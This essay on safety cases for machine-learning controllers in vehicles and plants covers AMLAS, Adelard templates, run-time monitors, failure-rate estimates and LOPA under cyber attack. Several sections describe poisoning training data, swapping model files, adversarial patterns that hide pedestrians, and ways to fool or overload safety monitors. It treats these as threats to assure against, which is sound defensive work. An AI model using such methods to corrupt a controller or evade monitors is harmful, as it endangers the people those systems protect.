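The nuclear paper covers "smart devices" that users can configure but not reprogram, such as radiation monitors, relays and turbine governors. Britain's existing assessments of these devices include code analysis and detailed supplier audits, and Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues expect assessors to extend both to security. They are less optimistic about patches, because a plant may have to weigh a known vulnerability against the risk that the update causes a fault, and the usual safety review may be too slow for either choice. The paper explains what an assessment should contain but does not present a finished case for a device. A small controller with frozen weights would fit its definition of a smart device quite well, although code analysis would reveal little about how the weights behave.

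The same group of engineers then turned the approach into two codes of practice, one for railways and one for road vehicles. As Bloomfield, Bishop, Butler and colleagues (2018) explain in *Supporting Stakeholders with Codes of Practice*, they started from the claim that cyber security poses no unacceptable risk to the safety and resilience of transport, and broke it down into claims about organisations, development, operation and other areas. They then compared the resulting principles with existing guidance to find gaps. The codes cover policy, development, defences during operation, incidents, design and cooperation with other organisations. BSI published the road code as PAS 11281 in 2018.

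Both codes describe outcomes and leave the method to the user, so they are easy to apply to different products but also easy to satisfy superficially. The codes' developers acknowledged in 2018 that they had not yet shown how following a code could contribute to a security-informed safety case. NPSA publishes the rail code, under which the safety case should provide assurance that the organisation has managed security threats to safety. NPSA's *Security-informed safety* (2023) also offers general guidance, worked examples based on real but anonymised systems, and guides to writing claims, arguments and evidence.

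Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher applied one step of the PAS 11281 risk assessment to an autonomous research vehicle in *Impact of security on safety*, guidance published by the University of York. They ran a HAZOP that included malicious acts among the possible causes of each hazard, concentrating on the connections to and from machine-learning components such as the object detector. They assumed attackers would be experts because anyone can buy a production car and practise on it.

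They found credible threats to the machine-learning components wherever an attacker could modify the inputs or outputs. For the camera, they recommended checking that the feed is live and the image is good enough. They also found dangerous attacks that bypass machine learning. A false target speed sent to the planner could make the vehicle hit an obstacle that its laser sensors had detected, and a false alarm could make it brake in the middle of a junction.

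This application is the most relevant to learned controllers, and its results are practical. But a HAZOP identifies what could go wrong without measuring how the trained component responds. A carefully altered image could pass both camera checks and still hide a pedestrian. The vehicle was also a research prototype not built to automotive standards, and the team acknowledges that a more mature vehicle might have given different results.

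### One case or two?

Johnson and Kelly, whose framework (SSAF) links separate assessments, object that many joint methods combine safety and security by ignoring real difficulties. Safety and security teams have different processes, vocabularies and information, and writing one document doesn't remove those differences. They add that no unified method has been widely adopted, mainly because such methods are unrealistic for complex projects.

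The objection about adoption has some support. In March 2025, twelve years after Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud published their method, SCSC still found little guidance on how to structure a combined safety and security argument. But slow adoption doesn't prove that a method is technically poor. Companies may avoid it because regulators don't ask for it, or because two departments would have to share a budget.

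Defenders of the single case can reply that when there are two documents, dangerous interactions get left out of both. In the braking example, neither team's original claims covered brakes delayed by a flood of junk messages. In a single case, the engineers would have to write both teams' claims under "the car brakes in time", where a reviewer is more likely to notice that one is missing. But a single case written by people who don't understand flooding attacks would have the same gap.

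Separate documents can also capture such interactions if the teams link them well. According to *Managing complexity and uncertainty of system safety and cyber security using SSAF*, a conference abstract on the framework, many existing pairs of standards cover only some interactions, and only at some stages of a system's life. Supporters of separate assessments make this criticism themselves, which suggests that the links in ordinary practice are weaker than their approach needs.

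The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Support for the single case comes mostly from illustrations by people who helped to invent the method, several of them at Adelard, a consultancy that also makes software for writing safety cases. Paulitsch and Bloomfield describe another application, to a gateway that controls data flow between security domains. These examples show that engineers can use the method and learn useful things from it, but they don't compare the results with those of two linked cases. Johnson's partial evaluation provides similarly modest support for linked cases.

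Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, has funded a trial of analysing security, safety and human factors together. *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors* (Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a "minimum viable product", an early version for testing the idea. The resulting government guidance, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors*, acknowledges that there had been no clear examples of how to combine the three in the government's Secure by Design approach. The trial concerned the analysis of requirements, so it is only indirect evidence about how to write a safety case.

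The two sides' practical proposals are closer than their slogans. NPSA's rail code, whose technical authors include Bloomfield and Stroud, treats safety and security as having separate lifecycles and calls for points at which the specialists meet. Johnson and Kelly want a shared argument about interactions. A sensible arrangement would be one argument at the top, with one person responsible for it, and separate analyses underneath. The security team could keep its attack trees and update them after every patch, but one person would be responsible for the claim that no attack within the threat model leads to a collision. The worst option is two documents with nobody responsible for that claim, and companies can easily end up there by following two standards.

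### Secret findings, scarce skills and the ALARP test

A safety case is more useful when many people read it. Operators learn the limits of the equipment, contractors learn which safeguards they must not disturb, and inspectors look for mistakes. But if the same document lists unpatched vulnerabilities and the route to the safety system, any reader could leak them. NPSA therefore wants security-informed analysis to be kept more confidential than is usual in safety work. According to the nuclear paper, even a description of the assessment techniques can help a capable attacker.

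One solution is to state the claims in the main document and keep the attack paths and test results in a restricted annex. The main document might include the claim that no level C attacker can disable both the controller and the trip, along with the name of the person who checked the evidence. Most readers would have to trust that check, but the regulator shouldn't have to, so at least one independent reviewer needs access to both parts and enough knowledge to understand them.

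Such reviewers may be hard to find. NPSA warns that people who oversee safety may not be competent in security, and it recommends training them and defining additional roles. Defining the necessary skills is also one of the five recommendations in the government's defence guidance. A learned controller makes the shortage worse because the reviewer has to understand machine learning too. A small panel is more realistic than one person with all three skills, but its members need to review the connections between their subjects together so that the single case does not become three separate ones.

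Showing that risk is ALARP is the most awkward problem. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud call it "problematical" for security, partly because safety and security requirements have to be traded against each other. The arithmetic is another obstacle. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would cause £50 million of harm and that a £200,000 safeguard would prevent it for 20 years. If p is the chance of the attack in any one year, and p is small, the expected benefit is roughly:

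benefit = p × 20 × £50 million = p × £1 billion

If the chance is one in 1,000 a year, the safeguard is worth £1 million, five times its cost, and the operator should buy it. If the chance is one in 100,000, the safeguard is worth £10,000. Its cost is then 20 times the benefit, and the operator could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Two honest experts could choose figures this far apart for an attack that has never happened at the plant.

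NPSA suggests mixing qualitative and quantitative methods, such as designing a system to withstand attackers up to a stated capability. An operator using this approach could list the safeguards it rejected for each level of attacker, along with their cost, the new faults they might introduce, and its reasons for rejecting them. This doesn't prove that the risk is ALARP, but it gives the regulator specific decisions to challenge. For example, an operator that claims to withstand level B attackers would struggle to justify leaving a maintenance port without a £50 lock.

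## Assuring the learned controller itself

A chemical reactor with a large enough relief valve can be safe even if its learned controller is not. A driverless shuttle bus has no equivalent safeguard. Its learned controller uses camera images to determine when to brake. A separate radar brake can stop the bus for a parked lorry but may react too late for a child who steps off the kerb. The claim that the bus will not hit anyone must therefore rest partly on the controller, so the safety case needs evidence of how the controller behaves when somebody interferes with it.

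### Why the controller has to carry part of the claim

Engineers could try to improve the radar brake until it protects the child too. The brake would then have to act for a child about to step out but not for one waiting at a bus stop, which is the judgement they trained the controller to make. A brake that can do this is probably a second learned controller, which also needs to be assured.

Direct evidence also helps assessors tell good controllers from bad ones. The controllers on the two sister ships reacted differently to a false radar echo, and testing them with such an echo could reveal that difference where an audit could not.

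Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which is compatible with assuring the controller itself as long as the separate protection stays. While the bus keeps its radar brake, the engineers need to show less about the controller in the situations that the brake covers. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection applies to a company that removes the brake because the controller did well in tests.

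### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for arguing that a trained component is safe comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development, each producing evidence and part of the safety argument. The method mainly addresses accidental failure, so a reviewer who expects an attacker also has to ask whether somebody could have corrupted the evidence. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing attacks on machine learning, argues that vulnerabilities arise throughout a model's life and that traditional cyber risk frameworks cannot deal with them adequately.

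Engineers start scoping with the whole bus. They take the hazards from its safety analysis and decide what the controller must do about them, such as identifying pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. They also describe the operating environment, the other components and the controller's interfaces. If the description covers rain and darkness but omits a mechanic who can reach the camera's data cable, none of the later evidence will account for that mechanic.

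The engineers then turn these duties into measurable requirements. In one of the York examples, the component must detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, across the expected range of lighting and regardless of the person's pose. AMLAS always requires targets for both performance and robustness. Robustness means coping with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for instance because a road is flooded or a sensor has failed. An attacker can look for a change that the requirements don't cover, such as a printed pattern on a coat. AMLAS allows security requirements only if they affect the safety of the model's output. A pattern that hides a pedestrian from the model clearly affects safety, so the engineers can add a requirement for it under AMLAS.

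In the data stage, the team checks that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. These checks can be demanding. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign in seven weather conditions, at seven times of day and with eight degrees of obstruction, complete data would cover 16,856 combinations. But poisoned data can pass all four checks. Suppose an attacker adds 50 images of pedestrians with yellow umbrellas to a set of a million and labels them as empty road. The completeness check would miss them because nobody listed umbrella colour as something to cover. If experts check the labels of 1,000 random images, they have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any of the 50.

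During learning, developers train several candidate models, try them on internal test data and select one. They keep a log of their decisions, including their choice of software tools. If an attacker replaces the selected model's file with a doctored one, the log still accurately describes the model the developers selected, but not the replacement.

A separate team then verifies the selected model with data the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues want these data hidden because developers could otherwise fix individual test cases without fixing the general weakness. Secrecy also hinders a saboteur, who could otherwise check that none of the verification images triggers a backdoor, but it does not help the testers find a trigger they never thought to include.

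The deployment stage covers installing the model in the bus, testing the complete system and monitoring it in service. The engineers predict how the model might go wrong and design the bus to remain acceptably safe when it does. AMLAS mentions attackers at this stage, listing "adversarial behaviours" among the causes of erroneous inputs. It also applies the stage to every later update. An intruder who controls the update channel can avoid the whole process by installing an untested model.

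The table separates the records that AMLAS requires from those that a security-informed case should add.

| Stage | Required by AMLAS | Security addition |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Descriptions of the system, environment and interfaces | Threat model; list of who can reach each interface |
| Requirements | Performance and robustness targets, with evidence that they are the right ones | Targets for inputs altered by an attacker of a stated capability |
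| Data | Log of decisions in collecting and processing the data; results of the data checks | Signed record of where each file came from; log of everyone who changed images or labels |
| Learning | Log of decisions and tools; internal test results | Fingerprints of the data, code and libraries; digitally signed model file |
| Verification | Log of the tests and of how the team kept its data from the developers | Access logs for those data; attack tests; fingerprint of the tested model |
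| Deployment | Log of predicted errors; test results for the complete system | Signature check whenever the model loads; log of every update |

Most of the additions are ordinary security practice and cost little. Only the attack targets and attack tests provide evidence of how the controller behaves, since a model trained on the umbrella images can still carry a valid signature.

### Records from development or attacks on the finished model?

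A company might prefer to skip most of these records and base its safety case on the failure of its strongest attacks against the finished controller. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a similar habit in safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which they find concentrate on the decision to deploy and pay too little attention to earlier design choices. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They also object to a published example that supports the claim "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

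This criticism applies more strongly to deliberate attacks on a controller. A hundred failed test attacks show only that those attacks failed, and an attacker can try a different one. Development records can rule out whole routes of attack, for example by showing that no outsider could write to the training data. But they cannot replace the tests, because a clean development process can still produce a controller that makes errors when shown a printed pattern.

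AMLAS also suits some controllers better than others because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label examples with the right answer and training finishes before the system enters service. The fuel tank policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, without labelled images. An attacker could poison its training by altering the simulator or reducing the penalty for a spill, so the signed records would need to cover both. Hawkins and colleagues expect their advice on requirements and data to help with systems that learn by trial and error, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes an adapted version called AMLAS-RL.

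### Adelard's templates and their defeaters

While York was writing AMLAS, the consultancy Adelard prepared argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl. The templates (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) cover requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, a safety monitor and later changes to the system. Users have to adapt them to their own product. The most useful part is the list of defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported.

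A defeater can challenge a claim in two ways. For the claim "the camera system detects pedestrians", a rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite, such as a trial in which the system missed several pedestrians. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim, such as by showing that a trial cited as support took place on an empty test track. The engineers have to answer each defeater with evidence, narrow the claim, or record the doubt that remains.

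The sensor template splits the argument into two branches. One uses evidence from development about whether the algorithm suits the task, the tools are trustworthy, the data are adequate and competent people did the training. The other uses evidence from real and simulated trials. Simulated trials can include accidents that would be too dangerous to stage, but their images may be unrealistic. Real trials are more convincing but difficult to repeat.

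Bloomfield and colleagues list "datasets have been poisoned" among the defeaters for the data, but their closing table of defeaters and mitigations for the sensor omits poisoning. The user therefore has to find an answer to it, and the provenance records and access logs in the table above would be part of that answer.

Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledged that the evidence available in 2021 could support little. One claim they considered plausible for the sensors of the time was that a system could track 80 per cent of the pedestrians visible for at least one second. They used published records of test drives to derive an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, of 89 crashes per million miles for one automated vehicle, compared with about two for conventional vehicles in the United States. The limit is high because it is based on 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles. These are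 occasions when a human driver took over, and a crash would not necessarily have followed. They concluded that learned sensors would probably need support from other parts of the design, such as a monitor.

### How a monitor decides

A run-time monitor is useful when checking a decision is much easier than making it. The bus's controller has to interpret a whole street scene, whereas a monitor could apply one rule: brake if the nearest object ahead is closer than the distance the bus needs to stop. Suppose that the bus travels at 8 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is:

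8 × 0.5 + 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 4 + 8 = 12 metres

If the controller commands the bus to continue and the radar detects an object 11 metres ahead, the monitor overrides the command and brakes. It does this whether the controller has misclassified a shadow, loaded a tampered-with model or received a forged image.

The Adelard template calls this kind of check a behaviour guard and adds two others. An environment guard checks whether conditions are within the system's design range, and could be as simple as a light sensor that detects dusk. A health guard checks for signs that the model itself is unstable. In one version, it makes small changes to the most influential parts of an image and counts how often the model gives the same answer. If the answer changes often, the guard treats the original answer as doubtful. When a guard detects a problem, the system can correct its course, slow down, stop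 temporarily or abandon the journey.

None of these guards catches everything. A tiny change in a learned component's input can sharply change its output while keeping it within the limits that a behaviour guard enforces. For example, a steering command of 5 degrees left may be within those limits when the safe command is 5 degrees right. The health guard could also miss a well-made attack, because an altered image may produce a stable but wrong answer.

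Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because the guards need more assurance than the component they check. They also warn that a guard and the component can fail from a common cause, such as relying on the same input data stream or satellite positions. In their calculation, if five sensors each have a precision and recall of 0.9 and fail independently, a majority vote raises both to 0.991. But if one printed pattern fools all five sensors, they all vote for the wrong answer.

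Against an attacker, the monitor should therefore not share any of the following with the controller:

- sensors, or preferably even the type of sensor, since a pattern that fools one camera may fool a second;
- the computer, the power supply and the network connection that carries its readings;
- passwords, maintenance laptops and the update channel.

The template covers much of the separation in the sensors and computers. The last item is an addition prompted by the Triton attack, which came through an engineering workstation. Bloomfield and colleagues refer users to PAS 11281 for how safety and security interact, and place the choice of threat model outside the template's scope.

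An attacker can target the monitor itself by feeding the system inputs that lower its confidence and force it into a degraded mode. For example, a poster with the right pattern could stop every bus that passes it. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers, so the safety case should include the chosen threshold and the reasons for it.

### Estimating how often the component fails

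Even with a monitor, engineers want to know how often the learned component will be wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate this for classifiers, which assign each input to a category such as "pedestrian" or "empty road". They divide all possible inputs into small regions and estimate two quantities for each: the chance that the next input in normal use falls within it, and the chance that the classifier gets such an input wrong. The overall failure probability is the weighted sum:

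λ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ = Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of region i in normal use, fᵢ is the failure probability within it, and m is the number of regions. The weights add up to 1.

In their simplest demonstration, each input is a point in a square, which they divide into 250 × 250 regions. The average failure probability across the regions is about 0.30 per cent, but it rises to 0.49 per cent when each region is weighted by how common inputs are there. The classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two categories, where inputs are also most common, so the plain average understates how often it would fail in use.

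The target for λ comes from the wider safety analysis. For an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines, Dong and colleagues used a HAZOP and a fault tree to trace how a misclassified object could bring the vehicle too close to a pipe. Engineers can work back from the acceptable rate of such events to the acceptable rate of misclassification. For a controller that outputs steering angles, they would also have to define which angles count as failures in each region.

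The method is much better than quoting a single test score, but it assumes that successive inputs are independent and that the collected data reflect normal use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that training data often don't reflect normal use, because developers deliberately include more of the rare cases. Even with perfect data, the formula gives the wrong answer once an attacker chooses the input. The figures below are invented for the bus. Each input is one camera image, and a failure is a missed pedestrian.

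| Region | Weight in normal use | Failure probability in the region | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Rain or dusk | 0.099999 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Pedestrian beside a particular striped pattern | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.0000009 |
| Total | 1 | | about 0.00019 |

In normal use, the classifier misses a pedestrian in about one image in 5,200. The striped pattern accounts for less than half a per cent of those failures, so a developer who wants to reduce λ has almost no reason to fix it. An attacker who paints the stripes beside a crossing gives that region a weight of 1. The classifier then misses the pedestrian in nine images out of ten, almost 5,000 times the estimated rate. The images are also no longer independent, because the stripes remain from one image to the next, so a vote over several images would not help much.

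Using the worst region's failure probability in place of the weighted sum would still be too optimistic, because each fᵢ is itself an average. If one image in a million within a region fools the classifier, fᵢ is only 0.000001, but an attacker who finds that image can use it every time. Dong and colleagues accept the view that proving the complete absence of such inputs is neither necessary nor realistic, and that their proportion matters more. This is sensible for accidents but not for attacks, in which a single reachable input may be enough.

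Formal verification proves mathematically that no input within a given range causes a failure. This is closer to the evidence required for a security argument, but the guarantees are usually narrow. Hawkins and colleagues note that a proof covering tiny changes to the pixels of one image is little evidence of how the model copes with rain. Nor is it much evidence of how the model copes with stripes on a wall.

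Training the model on deliberately altered images can help, but Dong and colleagues found that it reduced the average precision of detection from 0.98 to about 0.81 on a small wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs. They warned that a loss this large could make the system less reliable overall. A safety case can still use λ as evidence about ordinary failures, provided a separate claim, with its own tests, covers inputs that an attacker could choose.

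### What the EU AI Act requires

Providers of high-risk AI systems will need some of this evidence to comply with Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. It requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, with measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes and theft of confidential information. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require a safety case, but the security additions to AMLAS would supply much of the evidence needed for compliance.

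The Act covers only some physical infrastructure. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not include chemical reactors. The 2024 text also leaves some doubt about whether controllers count as safety components. Its definition includes parts whose failure endangers people, but an explanatory recital describes the infrastructure components as ones that protect the system without being necessary for it to function. A learned controller that runs a waterworks' pumps arguably fits the definition but not the recital. For aircraft, cars and ships' equipment, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to sector rules, so Article 15 does not bind their manufacturers directly.

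The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the supporting technical standards were late. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company without such a standard has to justify for itself what level of robustness is "appropriate" for a controller that somebody may attack.

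## Can an attack be given a probability?

The simplest way for a company to justify its controller would be to calculate how often an attack will cause an accident. Safety engineers already make the same kind of calculation for worn valves and failed pumps. Many security specialists object that nobody can do this for attacks, because it requires knowing how often people will attack.

### Multiplying through the layers

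The usual calculation in process plants is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, it became the subject of a book in 2001, after a 1997 conference on process safety had called for one. Engineers estimate how often an initiating event occurs and the probability that each protection layer fails when needed, then multiply the figures:

F = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

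Here F is the frequency of the accident, f is the frequency of the initiating event, and each p is one layer's probability of failure. Suppose that the chemical reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, and that its temperature trip and its relief valve each fail one time in 100. The reactor would burst at a rate of:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years

The company compares this with a target it has set in advance.

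*A Modified Layer of Protection Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* argues that attacks violate key mathematical assumptions behind LOPA. The reactor shows where the trouble lies. Cooling pumps fail at random and at a fairly steady rate, but attacks do not, and, as with the fuel tank, one intruder can defeat several layers at once. An intruder who stops the cooling and, like the Triton attackers, reaches the safety system too leaves only the relief valve:

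F = f(attack) × 0.01

The valve's 0.01 figure still applies because the intruder cannot reach the valve. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory. They argue that engineers should use failure statistics only for safeguards an attacker cannot reach and give "no or low credit" to the others. Under this rule, the main unknown is f(attack).

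### The case against a number

Records of past pump failures are a fair guide to future ones, but attackers change their behaviour as they learn about other attackers. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* that attackers innovate, adapt and use attacks that do not appear in any historical data. The IET's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020) also describes past data as unhelpful for predicting attacks, and warns that the likelihood of a given attack can change very quickly.

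The rate also depends on things an engineer cannot observe, such as who holds a grudge against the company. It may even depend on safeguards elsewhere. If the company strengthens the reactor's defences, the same attacker may turn to the fuel tank, raising the tank's risk even though the tank itself is unchanged.

Inventing a probability for an attack can cause harm. Wright and colleagues warn that discarding scenarios for their low probability creates a blind spot for deliberate attacks. The IET says that risk matrices, the grids that combine likelihood with severity, can be "extremely misleading" for security and have led to poor decisions. Its code treats quantitative assessment as a possible long-term aim but does not advocate it now. *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) goes further and calls the frequencies of deliberate human acts "impossible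 to define".

### The case for estimating anyway

Somebody still has to decide whether the reactor may run, and the IET concedes that whoever decides is applying "at least an implicit measure of likelihood". Decisions about spending on safeguards also imply a likelihood. In the earlier ALARP example, the safeguard pays for itself if the chance of attack is 1 in 5,000 a year, so an operator who rejects it as grossly disproportionate is acting as if the chance were well below that. A regulator can challenge that estimate more easily if it is written down.

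Ordinary safety figures are also less certain than they look. Wright and colleagues note that probabilistic risk assessment, the method nuclear engineers use to calculate the chance of a core meltdown, relies on expert judgement for rare events. It seems inconsistent for engineers to reject expert judgement about an unprecedented attack when they accept it about a pipe that has never burst.

Another example from the IET supports the sceptics at least as much as their opponents. Under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, engineers calculate a safety system's reliability from its hardware alone. For software, the standards require a rigorous development process and then accept that the software supports the required integrity level. Engineers have therefore worked for years with a calculation that leaves out programming errors. A sceptic can reasonably propose treating attacks the same way, with demanding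 security requirements and no probability.

Numbers are most useful for comparing safeguards. *Probabilistic evaluation of integrated safety–security protection plans for process facilities* proposes a way to compare the cost-effectiveness of plans for protecting chemical plants from intentional attacks. The method uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities. Such a comparison can be right even if the estimate of f is very poor. If a float switch prevents more harm per attack than a firewall and costs less, it is the better purchase whether attacks happen every ten years or every thousand.

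Wright and colleagues write that engineers must judge attacks by plausibility or feasibility because probabilistic analysis does not work for attacks, yet they also see benefits in a common probabilistic framework for cyber and safety events. The two positions are compatible if the framework calculates what happens after an attack without assigning a value to the attack rate.

### A factory vehicle steered by AI

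*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) applies the traditional methods to a learned controller. Chambers works in HSE's Science Division and presented the study at a research conference in Manchester. HSE funded the work, but its conclusions do not necessarily reflect HSE policy. The worksheets are conceptual, so their figures illustrate the method and are not measurements from a real vehicle.

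The vehicle is a small self-driving flatbed that carries materials and finished parts between machines. It navigates with cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and an AI system makes every steering and speed decision. Chambers adapts HAZOP, failure-mode analysis, fault trees and LOPA to the vehicle. For example, the adapted HAZOP adds guide words such as "overconfidence" and "drift".

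In the failure-mode analysis, each failure is scored on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three scores sets its priority.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Path planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
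| Adversarial attack on sensor inputs | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The attack has the highest severity and the lowest product, because Chambers gives it an occurrence score of only 2. That score is a guess, and the ranking depends on it. A score of 3 would raise the product to 240, in second place. A score of 4 would raise it to 320 and put the attack at the top:

10 × 4 × 8 = 320

A company that worked down the list would therefore deal with attacks first or last depending on a two-point difference in a guessed score. Multiplying the scores also suggests more precision than they have, because they are ranks, and a 4 does not necessarily mean "twice as often as a 2".

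Wright and colleagues recommend scoring cyber failures separately, which would at least stop a low guess about occurrence from hiding a severity of 10. They also consider failure-mode analysis poorly suited to scenarios with several independent failures, and an attacker can combine such failures. In Chambers's worksheets, the attack barely appears after this table. The fault tree for a collision has no branch for an attack, and neither of the two LOPA scenarios starts with one.

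### When one attack defeats three layers

The first LOPA scenario starts with concept drift, in which the AI becomes less accurate as the factory becomes different from the one it was trained on. Chambers assumes that drift causes a dangerous navigation error once in ten years and credits four layers with preventing a collision. The right-hand column of the table, which is not from the study, shows the case where a single attack defeats everything that depends on software or a network connection.

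| Protection layer | Probability of failure in the study | Probability of failure in the supposed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector in the vehicle's own software | 0.1 | 1 |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | 1 |
| Separate LiDAR collision-avoidance system | 0.01 | 1 |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the study's figures, the collision rate is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year

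This is once in a million years, ten times better than the target of once in 100,000. The following recalculation is likewise not Chambers's. In the supposed attack, only the emergency stop remains, so the vehicle meets the target only if:

f(attack) × 0.1 ≤ 0.00001, which gives f(attack) ≤ 0.0001 a year

Successful attacks of this kind would have to occur at most once in 10,000 years. No company could show this from experience. Even if attacks arrived at random and at a steady rate, showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 factory-years without a successful attack, because e^(−0.0001 × 30,000) is about 0.05. Thirty thousand factories could accumulate that many in a year, but if they all ran the same software, one newly discovered flaw could expose them all in the same week.

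The assumed attack may overstate the vulnerability of the LiDAR system, which has different sensors and a different algorithm. Chambers cites these differences as a reason to expect fewer shared failures. They protect well against drift, but not against an intruder if the same maintenance laptop can update both systems.

Chambers may also give the emergency stop too much credit by treating it as independent because it is hardware, separate from the AI software. But somebody has to press it, and the remote override needs an operator too. If the same person is responsible for both and has fallen asleep, both layers fail together. Counting the operator once instead of twice raises the study's collision rate to 0.00001 a year, exactly the target, even without an attacker. An attacker could also freeze the operator's screen so that the vehicle appears to be parked. If nobody then presses the button,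 the attack must occur less than once in 100,000 years to meet the target.

Chambers reaches a similar conclusion in general terms: engineers cannot assume that the layers are independent, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries.

LOPA becomes more useful when engineers run it backwards like this, because they can see how rare attacks must be without estimating how rare they are. They can then change the design until the answer is believable. In the second scenario, where a person steps into the vehicle's path, Chambers includes conventional safety laser scanners that fail one time in 100. Suppose that the factory adds such a scanner to the first scenario and wires it directly to the brakes, out of an attacker's reach. The requirement becomes:

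f(attack) × 0.1 × 0.01 ≤ 0.00001, which gives f(attack) ≤ 0.01 a year

The company now has to argue that successful attacks happen less than once in 100 years. This is still a judgement, but a security specialist could defend it with evidence about the factory's network and the people who might want to attack it.

### Assuming that the attack succeeds

Marszal and McGlone remove the attack rate from the analysis. They use the security PHA review, the kind of study that produced the earlier table of reactor safeguards. The team stops reviewing a scenario once it finds that no computer command could cause it, or that at least one safeguard is out of an attacker's reach. Otherwise, the team checks how serious the consequences are. It leaves minor scenarios to ordinary cyber security. For serious ones, it adds a safeguard that an attacker can't reach or sets a required security level.

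One example is a pressure vessel that separates liquid from fuel gas. An attacker who controls the plant's computers could close the gas outlet, and the rising pressure could burst the vessel. The attacker could also disable the alarm and freeze the reading on the operator's screen. But the vessel has a spring-loaded relief valve that works without the computers, so the review of this scenario ends there.

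When the only automatic trip runs on a computer, engineers can often duplicate it with simple electrical parts. For example, they can split the current from a temperature sensor and send one branch through a relay, which cuts the power to a valve when the current passes a set value. Marszal and McGlone claim that in a plant with such safeguards throughout, a trained attacker at an operator's desk could shut down the process but not cause physical damage.

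That claim is too strong. The review stops at the first safeguard out of the attacker's reach, but that safeguard can still fail. If a relief valve sticks one time in 100, an attacker who can close the outlet repeatedly may eventually burst the vessel. The review would be more convincing if it also covered how reliable the remaining safeguard is and how many attempts an attacker could make before somebody noticed.

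For the factory vehicle, the result depends on how the team classifies the emergency stop. Marszal and McGlone generally count an operator's action as open to attack, which makes sense when the operator relies on a screen. A worker who can see the vehicle and reach a button is harder to deceive, but may have only a second or two to react. A cautious team would give the button no credit and fit an automatic safeguard, such as a bumper switch wired to the brakes, along with a motor too weak to reach a dangerous speed.

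The team also brings likelihood back in when it chooses a security level. Marszal and McGlone set the level by the severity of the consequences, partly because they expect attackers to prefer targets where they can do more harm. That preference is plausible for a hostile government but much less so for a criminal looking for the plant with the weakest password.

A fault tree can support the same kind of reasoning when a system has too many connections to review one scenario at a time. The IET suggests adding successful attacks to the tree as events without probabilities, then finding each minimal cut set, a combination of events that is enough to cause the accident but would not be if any event were removed. If a set consists entirely of attacks, a targeted attack could cause the accident without any random failure. If one event alone is enough, the affected component is critical. For the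 factory vehicle, "attacker controls the shared computer" and "attacker freezes the operator's screen" might form such a set, but with the wired scanner in place, those two events would no longer be enough to cause the accident.

### Which decisions each method can support

Engineers can also rate how difficult an attack would be, as carmakers do under ISO/SAE 21434. The IET suggests using difficulty as a stand-in for likelihood. A difficulty rating leaves out the attacker's motive, but testers can at least investigate how hard an attack would be.

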